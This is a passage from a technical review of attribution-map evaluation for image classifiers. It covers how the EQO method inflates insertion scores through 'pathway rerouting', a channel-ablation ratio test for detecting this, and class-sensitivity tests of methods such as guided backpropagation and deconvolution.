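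Li and colleagues had measured 0.478 and 0.049 for expected gradients, so the later test may have used a faulty setting. Either way, this apparently random order beat IG's insertion score of 0.227, which suggests that IG is worse than random. But IG did far better than that order on deletion, scoring 0.027, which suggests that it finds decisive pixels quickly.

Zhang and McMillan then showed how to get a very high insertion score with a misleading map. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches directly for masks that maximise the score. It uses five fractions of the image to keep, from 10% to 90%, and for each one adjusts a soft mask by gradient steps to raise the class's logit. Each mask must contain the smaller ones, and the average of all five is the attribution map.

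| Method on ImageNet | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| Saliency map | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.076 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.102 | 0.139 |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.185 | 0.207 |
| EQO, constrained | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.117 | 0.121 |

Unconstrained EQO had by far the best insertion scores, although its maps consisted of small fragments. To find out how it managed this, Zhang and McMillan looked inside the network. For each photograph they switched off channels in the last feature block one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the class's probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and computed

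$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}} .$$

$\rho$ should be low if the inserted pixels affect the prediction through the features that supported the original one. Across the two networks, it was between 0.34 and 0.46 for the existing methods, but 0.79 and 0.82 for unconstrained EQO. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 left every method's score almost unchanged, so the result depended on which channels were switched off.

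Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, meaning that the partial images lead the network to the right class through features that contributed little to its prediction on the original photograph. In a second test, they ran EQO on an all-black image and targeted each of the other 999 classes in turn. The masks blended the black with another plain colour, and the resulting pattern alone made ResNet50 predict the target class in 97.1% of cases.

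The constrained version blocks any update that would push the network's internal activations further from their values on the original photograph. It reduced $\rho$ to 0.36 on VGG16 and 0.42 on ResNet50, and it almost never produced the requested class from a black picture. Its insertion score was also much lower, so a good part of the unconstrained version's score came from rerouting.

Zhang and McMillan didn't test AGI, BIG, NeFLAG or MFABA. None of these methods searches for a high insertion score, so the experiment gives no evidence that their maps reroute anything. It does undermine the claim that a higher insertion score alone shows that a map is more faithful. AGI would be a good candidate for the $\rho$ test, because it collects gradients from images that an attack has already pushed towards another class.

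The new test has limits too. Because $\rho$ is a ratio, IG can have a low value despite a very poor insertion score. Switching channels off may also put the network in an unnatural state. EQO still stood out on VGG16 when Zhang and McMillan used other layers and stopping points, but a similar test on a transformer didn't separate it from two established methods. No single check caught every failure. For example, one partly constrained version had a normal $\rho$ of 0.42 on VGG16 yet produced the requested class from a black picture in 95.2% of cases.

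### Whether the map changes with the class

A class-sensitivity test measures whether a method's map changes when the method explains a different class. Insertion and deletion don't test this because they track only one class. Guided backpropagation failed such a test in Kavak and Wachinger's measurements, quoted earlier, where a score of 1 means identical maps.

Deconvolution, an older method that passes only positive signals back through the network, scored 0.9999, meaning its maps are practically the same whichever class they are meant to explain. Yet its highest-ranked pixel fell on the object in 78% of cases, and its deletion score of 0.158 was better than IG's 0.264, though the averages cover different sets of networks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM located objects even better, at 84% and 91%, and their maps also changed little with the class. All three methods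 had a faithfulness correlation close to 0. Their maps mostly trace outlines, which can score well on a test based on object location without being good explanations.

Absolute values can hide class sensitivity. In the two-class linear model, explaining the other class means explaining $-f$, which reverses the sign of every credit. IG's (3, −2) becomes (−3, 2), and AGI's (0.9, 0.3) becomes (−0.9, −0.3) along the same path. A map of absolute values would be identical for both classes. Kavak and Wachinger found a milder version of this effect in real networks, where the signed gradient scored 0.48 and the absolute gradient 0.56.

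A low similarity score alone doesn't show that a map is faithful, because random noise maps would also score low. Some overlap between classes is also legitimate, since a beak may be evidence for two species of bird. For AGI, the test should also measure how much the map changes when only the sampled false classes change. Comparing against a random class is an easy test, because the network often gives that class almost no probability. Using the second most likely class would show whether the method can separate classes the network nearly confused.
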